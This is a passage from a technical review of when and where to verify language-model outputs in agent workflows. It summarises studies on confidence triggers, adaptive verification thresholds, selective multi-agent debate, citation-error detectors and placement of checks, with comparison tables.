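When a verifier is imperfect, checking may not be worthwhile at very high stakes. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyzes an agent that can act on a stored claim, check it once or abstain. Suppose the claim has a 10% chance of being false, the verifier gives the right verdict 80% of the time, a check costs 1 and abstaining costs 5. If the verifier confirms the claim, a 2.7% chance of error remains. Checking is the best choice only when the loss from acting on a false claim is between about 29 and 135. The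 agent should act without checking below that range and abstain above it, where the risk remaining after a confirmation is too large for the check to be worth its cost. With a perfect verifier, there is no upper limit as long as the check costs less than 4.5, which is the expected saving from not abstaining when the claim is true.

In the bus report, the city would abstain by leaving out the electric share. It should do so if a false share would do enough damage and no verifier can open the table.

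Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, studied systems in which a small model handles most questions and passes difficult ones to a larger model. Letting the small model abstain without consulting the larger one cut costs by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0% on average over six tests, while the abstention rate rose by 4.1%. The saving is possible because the two models tend to fail on the same questions, so the larger one would often have abstained or erred anyway.

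### Thresholds that adjust while the system runs

The formulas need a calibrated score and the share of responses that are wrong, and an operator may have neither. Kiyani and colleagues therefore designed *Selective Strong Verification*, an algorithm that adjusts both thresholds as results come in. The operator instead sets α, the largest share of wrong responses that may be accepted unchecked, and β, the largest share of correct responses that may be rejected unchecked.

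As before, the system runs the strong check on every response that scores between the thresholds. It also runs the strong check on a small random share of the other responses, and accepts or rejects the rest without it.

The upper threshold moves only when a strong check finds a wrong response:

- if the score was above the threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − α)/q
- otherwise, the threshold falls by ηα/q

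Here η is the step size and q is the probability that the system would check a response in that region. In the middle region, q is 1. Suppose η is 0.01, α is 0.10 and the system checks one in ten of the responses it would otherwise accept. A wrong response found among them raises the threshold by 0.09, while one found in the middle region lowers it by 0.001. The upward step is large partly because checking one in ten responses finds only a tenth of the errors among them, so each error found has to count for ten. The moves cancel out on average when 10% of wrong responses score above the threshold. A mirror-image rule uses correct responses and β to move the lower threshold.

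Without the random checks, the system would have no data on whether the responses it accepts are correct. If the research agent became overconfident and gave almost every figure a score of 0.97, the system could accept them all, and its thresholds would stay the same however many were wrong.

Random checks collect this evidence slowly, though. In the 1,000-message system, checking 5% of the 795 messages that didn't set off the trigger would take about 40 calls and find one or two errors. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) measured a similar delay in a system that must certify that its error rate is below a limit before it acts. On mathematics problems with a 40% limit, certification took 70 rounds on average with a check in every round, and 705 with checks in a random 10% of rounds. Checking less often also reduced the share of rounds in which the system acted from 92.8% to 46.7%.

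Kiyani and colleagues prove that their algorithm keeps both error rates near the targets whatever questions arrive and however poor the weak check is. After N wrong responses, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share accepted unchecked is at most α plus

(1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 log(4/δ)/(Nq)) + log(4/δ)/(3Nq)

where q is now the lowest checking probability in use. This margin can be very wide. With q at 0.1, η at 0.05 and δ at 0.05, it is above 100% after 100 wrong responses, so the guarantee is empty. After 10,000 it is about 10 percentage points, but a system with a 10% error rate would need 100,000 responses to get there.

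In Kiyani and colleagues' experiments, error rates were much closer to the targets than the guarantee requires. When both targets were 5%, the final error rates were between 4.3% and 5.4%. However, they used different step sizes and starting thresholds for different tests, so the algorithm may need some tuning.

In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini filled in 4×4 Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. The weak check was DeepSeek-Chat, which scored each move, and the strong check was a program that knew the solution.

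| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Selective, targets of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Selective, targets of 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Selective, targets of 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Selective, targets of 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Weak check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With targets of 1%, the system used 46% fewer strong checks, and its solve rate was 1.1 percentage points lower. Tightening the targets to 0.1% raised the number of checks to 3.31 but didn't increase the solve rate. Even with a perfect check on every move, more than half of the puzzles went unsolved, because rejecting a wrong digit doesn't ensure that the model finds the right one.

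The saving was smaller on the hardest MATH problems. Running the strong check on every answer solved 63.5% of them with 2.8 checks per problem, while the selective system solved 60% with 2 checks per problem, or 29% fewer. The weak check had an AUROC of 0.74 on these problems and 0.88 on easy ones. It also gave more scores near the middle of the range, so the system used the strong check more often.

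The strong check for mathematics was GPT-4o, which compared each answer with the correct one. An operator who already had the correct answer would not need the model's. These results therefore show how well the algorithm decides when to use a nearly perfect check, and the saving could be quite different with a verifier that misses errors or causes flips. With such a verifier, the algorithm would keep its error rates near their targets as measured by the verifier's verdicts, but the true rates could be higher.

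### Choosing among several cheap checks

One weak check may suit easy questions and another hard ones. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, extend the algorithm to several weak verifiers, each with its own two thresholds. For each response, the system picks one verifier at random, giving better odds to those that have done well. It judges them by the loss

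λ(s − g)² + (1 − λ)c

where s is the verifier's score, g is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is wrong, c is the verifier's cost, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and cost. The cost is always known, but the accuracy part is available only when the system has used that verifier and also called the strong check, which the paper calls the oracle. The algorithm gives these rare observations extra weight, much as Selective Strong Verification does with its random checks.

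The score combines the verifier's rating with how closely the response agrees with other answers to the same question. When a random check shows that a response in the accept region is wrong, the system learns from the result but still accepts the response, which is odd for practical use.

Hajihashemi and Shen tested two small verifiers, Qwen2-1.5B at a cost of 0.10 and Qwen2.5-3B at 0.20, against an oracle call at 1.0. GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each question. The table shows the share of questions solved and, in parentheses, the average verification cost per response.

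| Test | Qwen2-1.5B alone | Qwen2.5-3B alone | Choice between both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 67.8% (0.37) | 69.8% (0.34) | 73.3% (0.31) |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 75.0% (0.37) | 72.5% (0.40) | 85.5% (0.37) |
| Factual questions (TriviaQA) | 80.3% (0.29) | 80.5% (0.34) | 83.3% (0.28) |
| Algebra (DeepMind Mathematics) | 92.7% (0.27) | 93.8% (0.37) | 96.7% (0.26) |

The combined system was the most accurate and the cheapest in every row, but choosing between verifiers may not be the main reason. Both verifiers gave wrong MATH answers an average rating of about 0.83, so the ratings alone did little to identify wrong answers. Agreement between answers may have helped more, but the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of choosing between verifiers.

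The single-verifier systems also did surprisingly badly at meeting their targets, which the original algorithm was built to do. With a target of 20%, they accepted 77% and 58% of wrong MATH answers unchecked, whereas Kiyani and colleagues stayed close to their targets. Short tests, weaker verifiers or poor tuning could explain the difference. Whatever the cause, the combined system leads partly because it was compared with systems that missed their targets.

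The MATH cost is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The combined system called the oracle for 19.5% of responses, which leaves an average cost of 0.113 for the small verifiers. To reach that average, the system would have to use the lower-cost one about 87% of the time. But Hajihashemi and Shen report that the system chose it with a probability of 0.55 on easy problems and 0.19 on hard ones, which implies a total cost of at least 0.34. The system would then cost at least as much as the larger verifier alone.

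### When errors are rare, most alarms are false

A trigger's usefulness also depends on how common errors are. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 messages are wrong instead of 100. The same trigger fires on 14 wrong messages and 147 correct ones, so 91% of its alarms are false. About 9 errors remain and the verifier damages about 7 correct messages, leaving about 16 wrong messages, only slightly fewer than the original 20. Checking everything would leave 4 errors but damage 49 correct messages, more than doubling the number of wrong ones. At L = 40, the trigger still beats never checking, with a total cost of 660 against 800. At L = 10, never checking is better, because the trigger's total cost is 396 against 200.

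Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, show the same effect with tools that look for invented or inaccurate citations. Their test set has 2,526 references, covering 14 kinds of error. Since every flag needs a human to confirm it, the tools act as triggers for human review. The share of flags that are right is

db / (db + e(1 − b))

where b is the share of citations that are false, d is the share of false citations the tool flags, and e is the share of real citations it flags. The last column below assumes that 2% of citations are false.

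| Tool | False citations flagged | Real citations flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% |

If 20 of 1,000 citations were false, GPT-5.1 would flag about 17 of them, along with 403 real ones. The true share of false citations may be lower than this 2%. An audit that Kim, Brendel and Reizinger cite found invented citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at the NeurIPS 2025 conference (1.1%), and each paper has many citations. If 0.5% of citations were false, only 2.9% of Opus 4.7's flags and 1.0% of GPT-5.1's would be right.

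A flag that is probably wrong can still be worth a human's time. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the basic rule reduces to p > c/L. An Opus 4.7 flag is then worth reviewing if a false citation in print costs more than about nine reviews, and a GPT-5.1 flag if it costs more than 25. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger similarly recommend tools that raise few false alarms when reviewers are scarce, and tools that miss few errors when an error in print is very costly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags are right more often than any others in the table, but it misses more than half of the false citations.

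Sending a model only the doubtful cases reduces false alarms. In one system built by Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, a rule-based program first compared 1,119 citations with bibliographic databases. It decided 882 by itself and passed the other 237 to GPT-5.1, which could look them up. Together they flagged 97.4% of false citations and 3.9% of real ones. When GPT-5.1 judged every citation and could call the same program as a tool, it flagged 98.0% of false citations and 47.0% of real ones. If 2% of citations were false, about a third of those flagged by the two-stage system would actually be false. These results are probably a best case, because the researchers developed the program alongside the test.

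A well-chosen threshold can go out of date even if the operator changes nothing. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger ran Opus 4.7 in May and September 2026 with the same prompt, settings and citations. In May it flagged 75.2% of false citations and 7.2% of real ones; in September it flagged 90.6% and 15.4%. If 2% of citations were false, the share of its flags that were correct would have dropped from 17.6% to 10.7%, and reviewers would have had roughly twice as many flags to read.

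## What has selective checking saved, and what has it missed, in experiments?

The value of a trigger depends on what the system would do without it. The system might check every answer, check none, or give the model more tokens for its first attempt so that fewer answers need a check. Most experiments compare triggers only with the first two alternatives, but Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) tested all three in *Think Again or Think Longer?*.

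### A second look or a longer first attempt

SEVRA uses one small model, Qwen3-4B, both to solve problems and to check the answers. The model gets up to 4,096 tokens for a first attempt. A classifier then scores the attempt, and if the score reaches a threshold, the model gets up to 4,096 more tokens to run at least two checks, such as substituting the answer back into the problem or solving it another way. The model should keep its answer if the checks pass and repair it if they don't.

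The classifier predicts whether a check would repair the answer, unlike a confidence trigger, so a wrong answer that the model can't fix should not trigger a check. Dip and colleagues ran the check on 2,000 problems from the MATH set, recorded which wrong answers became right, and trained the classifier on the results. Its inputs include the attempt, the attempt's length and whether the model ran out of tokens. They finalized the classifier and its threshold before testing on MATH500 and on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems. This table gives harmful flips as a share of all problems.

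| Test and policy | Accuracy | Answers checked | Harmful flips | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, never check | 59.0% | 0% | 0% | 4,313 |
| MATH500, check everything | 75.5% | 100% | 2.2% | 8,125 |
| MATH500, selective | 76.3% | 48.2% | 1.0% | 7,104 |
| MATH500, longer first attempt | 76.0% | 0% | 0% | 5,124 |
| GSM8K, never check | 93.4% | 0% | 0% | 1,180 |
| GSM8K, check everything | 93.4% | 100% | 1.25% | 2,932 |
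| GSM8K, selective | 94.5% | 3.0% | 0% | 1,335 |
| GSM8K, longer first attempt | 94.5% | 0% | 0% | 1,157 |

On MATH500, selective checking's 0.8-point lead over checking everything is not statistically significant (p = 0.103), but its reduction in harmful flips is significant (p < 0.001). The gain over never checking equals repairs minus flips, which implies that checking everything repaired 18.7% of the answers and selective checking repaired 18.3%. Over 500 problems, selective checking therefore made about two fewer repairs and about six fewer harmful flips.

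Selective checking skipped more than half of the checks but cut total tokens by only 13%, because the skipped checks would have been shorter. They would have averaged about 2,000 tokens each, while the checks it ran averaged about 5,800.

Doubling the token limit for the first attempt worked about as well as selective checking and used 28% fewer tokens. The short limit had caused most of the errors. The model ran out of tokens on 45.4% of the MATH500 problems and got only 11.9% of those right, compared with 98.2% of the ones it finished. Unfinished attempts accounted for 200 of the 205 wrong answers. A one-line rule that checked exactly those attempts would have scored about 75.7%, so Dip and colleagues don't claim that SEVRA detects reasoning errors in general.

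On GSM8K, the model ran out of tokens on only 38 problems, and the trigger fired about 40 times. If those checks covered all 38, as the results suggest, about 60% of the 87 wrong answers went unchecked. But checking them with this verifier would have helped little. Among the finished attempts, checking everything repaired two or three wrong answers and damaged about 16 correct ones.

The check did the most harm on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.49% to 72.32%, because the check made more than three correct answers wrong for each wrong answer it fixed. A majority vote over five answers raised accuracy to 78.38%, but used about five times as many tokens as a single answer. The main results include no selective policy for this test, so they don't show whether a trigger trained on mathematics would have prevented the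 drop in accuracy.

### Debates that start only when needed

Other systems respond to a trigger with a debate among several agents. *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such system, DOWN. One agent answers first, and the system averages the probabilities of all the tokens in its response. If the average is above a threshold, the answer stands. Otherwise two more agents answer, and then each of the three reads the others' answers and confidence scores and revises its own. A majority vote or a judge picks the final answer.

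A question takes six calls if it goes to a debate with a vote and one call if the debate is skipped, so the average number of calls shows how often the trigger fired. MUSR has 756 questions about short stories, and StrategyQA has 229 questions with unstated reasoning steps. The share of questions debated is in parentheses.

| Model | MUSR: one answer | MUSR: always debate | MUSR: DOWN | StrategyQA: one answer | StrategyQA: always debate | StrategyQA: DOWN |
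|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0% | 44.6% | 45.5% (10%) | 70.7% | 70.1% | 71.2% (31%) |
| Ministral-8B | 51.1% | 48.5% | 53.7% (10%) | 67.7% | 70.7% | 68.1% (43%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.8% | 57.3% | 57.1% (16%) | 78.2% | 79.0% | 80.8% (18%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.3% | 57.3% | 57.8% (0.4%) | 80.3% | 80.3% | 82.5% (1.4%) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.8% | 58.7% | 59.4% (6%) | 78.4% | 79.9% | 77.7% (33%) |

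DOWN was more accurate than constant debate in seven of the ten comparisons, and it used between 1.0 and 3.2 calls per question instead of six. Its lead over a single agent is less certain. With Llama-3.3-70B, DOWN debated only three StrategyQA questions but got five more right than the single agent, so the first answers must have differed between the two runs, perhaps because the prompts did.

The trigger also missed many errors. Llama-3.3-70B got about 330 MUSR questions wrong by itself, and DOWN triggered debate on about three questions, so about 99% of the errors went unchecked. For GPT-4o-mini, at least 64% went unchecked. A likely cause is that the trigger relies on average token probability, which easily predicted words keep high.

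In a separate test on StrategyQA, Eo and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.9 and examined the answers that debate changed. With GPT-4o-mini, 34% of DOWN's changes turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 50% for constant debate. With Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 13% and 60%. But when the three agents used different models, DOWN did worse, with 47% compared with 31% for constant debate.

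The exact threshold had little effect on accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B. Lowering it by 0.1 reduced the average number of calls from 2.5 to 1.2, and raising it by 0.1 increased the average to 3.5. Accuracy stayed between 69.9% and 71.6%, a range of four questions.

*iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) raises two objections to triggers of this kind. Choosing the threshold requires labelled answers from the same task, which an operator may not have. In the paper's tests, models also often assigned high confidence to wrong answers, even when their reasoning was full of hedges.

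In iMAD, the first agent must answer, argue for a plausible alternative and state its confidence in both. The system extracts 41 features from the text, including hedging words, contrasts and readability, and a small neural network combines them with the stated confidence into a score. If the score is below 0.7, three agents debate the question. Fan and colleagues trained the network on two question sets that they didn't use for testing. The network is meant to find errors that a debate can repair, but unlike SEVRA's classifier, it learned from labels that show only whether the first answer was right.

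These are the results with Gemini 2.0 Flash. OKVQA, VQA-v2 and ScienceQA include images. The last two columns give the share of the first agent's errors that the system never debated, and the share of all questions on which the system skipped a debate that would have corrected an error. Both are calculated from the paper's breakdown of decisions.

| Test | One answer | Always debate | iMAD | Debated | Errors not debated | Repairs missed |
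|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.6% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 13.5% | 65% | 4.8% |
| MMLU | 86.8% | 89.5% | 89.2% | 7.5% | 70% | 3.5% |
| GSM8K | 71.3% | 76.4% | 84.8% | 21.9% | 34% | 2.9% |
| OKVQA | 88.3% | 89.8% | 90.3% | 4.4% | 78% | 2.3% |
| VQA-v2 | 77.5% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 7.2% | 79% | 4.9% |
| ScienceQA | 86.0% | 89.4% | 90.8% | 10.1% | 59% | 2.2% |

iMAD used 57% to 70% fewer tokens than debating every question. The paper's headline saving of 92% comes from a comparison with a much larger debate among five agents. Accuracy held up because constant debate turned between 3.4% and 14.0% of all answers from right to wrong, while iMAD did this to 2.7% at most.

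Fan and colleagues rate up to 95.9% of iMAD's decisions as beneficial, including decisions to skip a debate that would not have corrected a wrong answer. That is a fair way to judge when to call this particular debate, but the wrong answer still reaches the next agent, and a verifier with outside evidence might have caught it.

The large gain on GSM8K may not be typical. Gemini 2.0 Flash alone solved only 71.3% of these problems, compared with 88.4% on a variant of the test in the study by Yoa and colleagues. Fan and colleagues limited outputs to 512 tokens, which may have cut off some solutions, as the short limit did in SEVRA.

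iMAD also beat DOWN on all six tests, by 0.9 to 12.2 points, with 7% to 26% more tokens. This supports the argument against carrying a fixed threshold from one task to another, because Fan and colleagues ran DOWN at 0.8, the value they took from the original paper, without adjusting it. It doesn't show that iMAD would beat a confidence threshold tuned for the task. iMAD has a threshold too, which they tuned on separate data, so its main change is a richer score.

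*SELENE* (Verma, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that collects answers from several agents, then starts a debate if their reasoning differs in meaning or their stated confidence differs from the probability the model gives the answer. With GPT-4 Turbo, the system skipped 58% of debates on BoolQ, 43% on CosmosQA (a test of everyday reasoning), and 27% on Amazon's own questions about its product catalog.

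Accuracy on the skipped questions was 0.8 to 1.6 points lower than with constant debate. Token use on BoolQ fell from 3.7 times that of a single agent to 1.4 times. The 1.4 figure is hard to explain, since even a skipped question needs answers from at least two agents.

SELENE's rule also misses cases where agents agree on an answer but are unsure of it. Suppose two research agents both report 4,200 electric buses with a stated confidence of 0.62, and the model's own probability is also 0.62. Neither signal triggers a check, because the agents agree and their stated confidence matches the model's probability, so the system accepts the figure.

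### When more debate made results worse

Raising DOWN's threshold made it debate more questions, which mostly added computation. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, found that past a certain point more debate also reduced accuracy on their main measure. Their system reads two passages from a student essay and decides whether the first supports the second, attacks it or has no relation to it. A manager agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash gives each label a probability. If no probability exceeds the threshold, two agents debate for two rounds, each arguing for one of the two most likely labels, and a judge based on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro decides.

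The test had 2,407 pairs of passages. Macro F1 counts the three labels equally, while weighted F1 gives more weight to the common ones.

| Threshold | Pairs debated | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debate | 0 | 0.562 | 0.656 |
| 0.50 | 168 (7%) | 0.571 | 0.664 |
| 0.60 | 286 (12%) | 0.583 | 0.670 |
| 0.70 | 332 (14%) | 0.585 | 0.672 |
| 0.75 | 1,160 (48%) | 0.571 | 0.680 |
| 0.80 | 1,184 (49%) | 0.570 | 0.678 |
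| Debate everything | 2,407 (100%) | 0.561 | 0.664 |

At the 0.70 threshold, debate improved 84 predictions and worsened 48. Debating all the pairs improved 249 and worsened 236, so the 2,075 extra debates improved 165 predictions and worsened 188, even though a stronger model judged them. Baba and Chudziak suggest that debate creates doubt where there was none, because one agent has to build a plausible case for an unlikely label.

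The best threshold depends on the measure, however. Macro F1 peaks at 0.70, with 332 pairs debated, while weighted F1 peaks at 0.75, with 1,160. Only 42 pairs in the test have the "attack" label, so a few of them can change macro F1 noticeably. The signal is also coarse. The manager gave 828 pairs a top probability between 0.70 and 0.75, probably because models tend to output round numbers, and no threshold can separate pairs with the same score.

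Gemini 2.5 Pro alone had a macro F1 of 0.578, so the selective system led by only 0.007. Baba and Chudziak did not test that difference for significance, and they chose 0.70 using results on the test set.

### A cheap verifier before an expensive one

A trigger can also decide which verifier to use. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) first gave each claim and its source document to jev-1.13.0, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns "supported" or "not supported" with a probability and writes no text. If the model's confidence was too low, they sent the claim to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. Both authors work at CustomGPT.ai, which sells claim verification and is a paying customer of both model providers.

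The simulation of this cascade used stored answers to 495 claims that people had labeled, 198 of them unsupported. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims.

| Policy | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims passed | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| jev-1.13.0 alone | 73.27% | 23.23% | $0.05 |
| Cascade | 74.10% | 19.22% | $2.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra on every claim | 73.83% | 14.14% | $8.93 |

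The cascade cost 67% less than using Astra for everything, with no detectable difference in balanced accuracy. But the sample is small, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.85 to +4.15 points. The cascade also let through about 38 unsupported claims, ten more than Astra did. This increase matters more than the accuracy result in a system meant to stop false claims, though it falls just short of statistical significance after correcting for multiple tests (p = 0.057).

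The saving may not come from the confidence signal. Sending a random 31% of claims to Astra cost $2.81 per thousand and scored 73.36%, which was not statistically distinguishable from Astra's own score. Jev's confidence had an AUROC of 0.722 for detecting its errors. Jev reported a probability of exactly 0 or 1 on ten of its 100 errors, so any threshold that lets fully certain answers through would leave those ten unchecked.

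Do Rosario and Atef also tried choosing the threshold on the same claims they used to test the cascade. It scored 75.82%, 1.72 points more than when they chose the threshold on separate claims. A similar gain from tuning on the test data could account for all of Baba and Chudziak's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Checks a model runs on itself

Reasoning models, which write long working notes before they answer, often check their work without any external trigger. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the notes that four open models, including Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B, wrote on mathematics problems, and used GPT-5 to label each step. In Qwen3-8B's notes, 40% to 58% of the steps in which the model reflected on its own work rechecked an earlier result, and about 85% to 95% of those rechecks only confirmed it. Reflection was most frequent on MATH500, which is easier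 than the competition problems in the study.

One method uses the results of past rechecks to decide whether a new one should continue. When the model begins a recheck, the system looks up similar ones from earlier problems. If those rarely found an error, the system inserts a short instruction to move on. This cut token use by up to 20.3% while maintaining accuracy.

Rechecking can be worthwhile even when it usually confirms the result. If between 5% and 15% of rechecks correct an error, a recheck is worth running whenever the loss from an error would be more than about 7 to 20 times the resources the recheck uses. Some rechecks labeled "confirmed" may also be verifier misses, because the label covers any recheck that finds no error, including one that repeats the original mistake.

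### How much damage the checks did

These studies also give the two numbers used in the previous section's rule: the share of wrong answers that a check repairs (s) and the share of correct answers that it damages (f). The last column gives f / (s + f), the rule's minimum when a damaged answer is as harmful as any other error. All rows come from runs that checked or debated every answer.

| Check and test | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers damaged | Lowest chance of error worth checking |
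|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check, MATH500 (Qwen3-4B) | 46% | 3.7% | 8% |
| Self-check, GSM8K (Qwen3-4B) | 19% | 1.3% | 7% |
| Self-check, CommonsenseQA (Qwen3-4B) | 8% | 7.8% | 51% |
| Debate, OKVQA (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 42% | 3.9% | 8% |
| Debate, MedQA (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 51% | 8.6% | 14% |
| Debate, GSM8K (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 67% | 19.6% | 23% |

On CommonsenseQA, this self-check would be worth running only on answers that were more likely wrong than right. The rates are averages over all answers, and the answers that set off a trigger may be harder to repair. Still, the rates show that an operator can't reuse one task's threshold on another, even with the same model and check.

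### The studies against each baseline

This table compares selective checking with the two common baselines, in percentage points. It averages DOWN's results over five models and iMAD's over six tests. The argument-relations row uses macro F1 and the claim-verification row uses balanced accuracy. For claim verification, "never" means using only jev-1.13.0 and "always" means using GPT-6 Astra on every claim.

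| System and test | Share checked | Gain over never checking | Gain over always checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEVRA, MATH500 | 48.2% | +17.3 | +0.8 |
| SEVRA, GSM8K | 3.0% | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| DOWN, MUSR | 8% | +1.9 | +1.4 |
| DOWN, StrategyQA | 25% | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| iMAD, six tests | 11% | +5.3 | +1.7 |
| Argument relations | 14% | +2.3 | +2.4 |
| Claim verification | 29.9% | +0.8 | +0.3 |

Compared with always checking, selective checking mainly saves computation. Its gains in accuracy are small, and iMAD's average gain falls to 0.4 points when GSM8K is excluded. These gains depend on checks sometimes turning correct answers into wrong ones, which selective checking can avoid by skipping them. In the Sudoku test of Selective Strong Verification, where the strong check was never wrong, checking every move was the most accurate policy.

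A useful trigger should also beat checking the same number of answers at random. Do Rosario and Atef ran this control, and their trigger did not clearly beat random checking. For two other studies, we can estimate how random checking would have performed. Debating a random 332 pairs of passages would have improved about 34 predictions and worsened about 33, compared with 84 and 48 at Baba and Chudziak's threshold. Debating a random 13.5% of the MedQA questions would have raised accuracy by about 0.7 points, compared with 5.4 for iMAD. In both studies, the trigger clearly helped find answers that debate could improve.

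Only Dip and colleagues tested a longer first attempt. On MedQA, iMAD used 1,300 tokens per question and the single agent used 653, but no comparison gave the single agent 1,300. Dip and colleagues recommend setting the token budget for the first attempt before adding selective checks. That should help most when a token limit causes the errors. The research agent in the bus report finished its answer, so extra tokens would help it correct the swapped digits only if it used them to reread the table.

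## Where in a workflow should checks go, and what happens when they come late?

Most experiments with triggers check a single answer to a single question. In a workflow, the operator also has to choose which agents' messages to check and whether the next agents should wait for the verdict.

### Which step does the most damage when it fails

Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, studied the first choice with *fault injection*, which means breaking one step on purpose and measuring what happens to the final result. They treat a workflow as a graph in which each node is one agent's step and each arrow carries its output to another agent. They ran each workflow normally, then introduced one of three faults at a chosen node:

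- a changed instruction, so that the agent does the wrong task
- missing context, so that the agent loses some or all of the earlier messages
- a faulty output in place of the agent's own

After introducing a fault at a node, the researchers reran every later step and recorded how much the accuracy of the final result changed. The node's vulnerability is the average change over many faults. To keep the faults realistic, they used the frequencies that Cemri and colleagues found in failed multi-agent runs: 29% changed instructions, 19% missing context and 53% faulty outputs. They also turned off random sampling so that variation between runs wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the fault.

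The study covered more than 100 workflows and 15,000 execution traces on reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks. Final nodes were the most vulnerable, followed by initial nodes and then those in between. Nodes that received more messages were also more vulnerable, but the number of agents a node sent its output to made little difference.

An early error has more steps to spread through but also more chances to be repaired, so it doesn't necessarily matter most. In the chains that Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues studied, each later agent corrected about 35% of false claims. At that rate, an error by the first of three agents reaches the end 42% of the time, while an error by the last agent always does. Initial nodes still rank above the middle ones because an agent that misreads the task at the start can send every later agent in the wrong direction.

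An early error is just as bad as a late one when no later agent can correct it. In the bus report, neither the analysis agent nor the report agent opens the transport table, so neither can correct the count of 4,200, and the error reaches the final sentence.

Vulnerability also doesn't include how often each node fails. Suppose a fault at the first node ruins half of the final results and a fault at the last node ruins all of them. If the first node fails 20% of the time and the last only 2%, the first causes five times as many bad results (10% against 2%). An operator who knows the failure rates should multiply each node's failure rate by its vulnerability before deciding where to check.

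The placement rule in *Sherlock* uses only the shape of the graph. With a budget of k checks, it chooses the final node first, then the initial node, then the remaining nodes in order of how many messages they receive. Ro and colleagues found that the rule consistently gave higher accuracy than random or evenly spaced placement with the same budget and the same method of choosing verifiers. Two of the three benchmarks in that evaluation had also supplied traces for deriving the rule, so the test was fairly favorable to it.

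With a budget of one check, the rule would check the report agent's sentence that 70% of the buses are electric. A verifier that sees only that sentence would probably pass it. Checking the research agent's message against the table would stop the error. The rule doesn't account for what evidence a verifier has at each node, which may matter more than the node's position when agents don't pass their sources along.

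### Choosing a verifier for each step

*Sherlock* can attach any of five verifiers to a node. The same model can criticize and revise its answer, or a larger model can supply the criticism. The system can also take the majority of several answers, have a judge compare two models' answers, or have models debate before a judge decides. Checking an output once can cost up to 53 times as much as producing it and take up to 29 times as long. More expensive verifiers were not reliably better, and some verifiers made results worse.

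The system therefore scores each verifier v on a task by

utility(v) = accuracy gain − λ × cost

where λ is the accuracy the operator wants in return for each unit of cost. Suppose self-criticism gains 4 points at a cost of 2, and debate gains 7 points at a cost of 6. If λ is 1, self-criticism wins by 2 to 1. If λ is 0.5, debate wins by 4 to 3. During training, a small classifier reads each task prompt and learns to favor the verifiers whose utility is above the average for that task.

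Implementation details can matter more than the choice of verifier. On tool-use tasks, the model scored 65.8% alone and 71.4% when a judge model picked the existing answer closest to the majority. When the same judge wrote out the majority answer instead, the score was 39.7%. Ro and colleagues explain that the judge's specialized training had made it worse at following formatting instructions.

A node's position determines whether it gets a check, and the prompt determines which check, regardless of the message. Checking confident messages at the chosen nodes avoids some errors that a confidence trigger would miss, but doubtful messages at other nodes pass unchecked. An operator could use a confidence or disagreement signal to trigger checks at the nodes that the budget leaves out.

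### When a cheap check beats a better one

A fixed choice of verifier can also become wrong while the system runs, as when the test program in Anand and Singh's model shares a fault with the tool it tests. The operator can't see the fault directly, only mismatches that make it more or less likely. Let b be the probability that the test is degraded. Its expected catch rate is then

ρ × [1 − (1 − δ)b]

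where ρ is its catch rate when healthy and δ is the fraction of that rate that survives the fault.

Suppose an error causes a loss of 40 units, 10% of the inputs to a step are corrupted, and agents make new errors 5% of the time. A check that caught every inherited error would be worth 40 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 3.8 units by the formula given earlier. The test uses 0.5 units and catches 80% of inherited errors when it works properly but only 10% when degraded. A more reliable check, which samples several new answers, uses 2 units and always catches 90%.

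| Chance that the test is degraded | Net value of the test | Net value of the sturdier check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.54 | 1.42 | Test |
| 20% | 2.01 | 1.42 | Test |
| 42% | 1.42 | 1.42 | Either |
| 70% | 0.68 | 1.42 | Sturdier check |
| 100% | −0.12 | 1.42 | Sturdier check |

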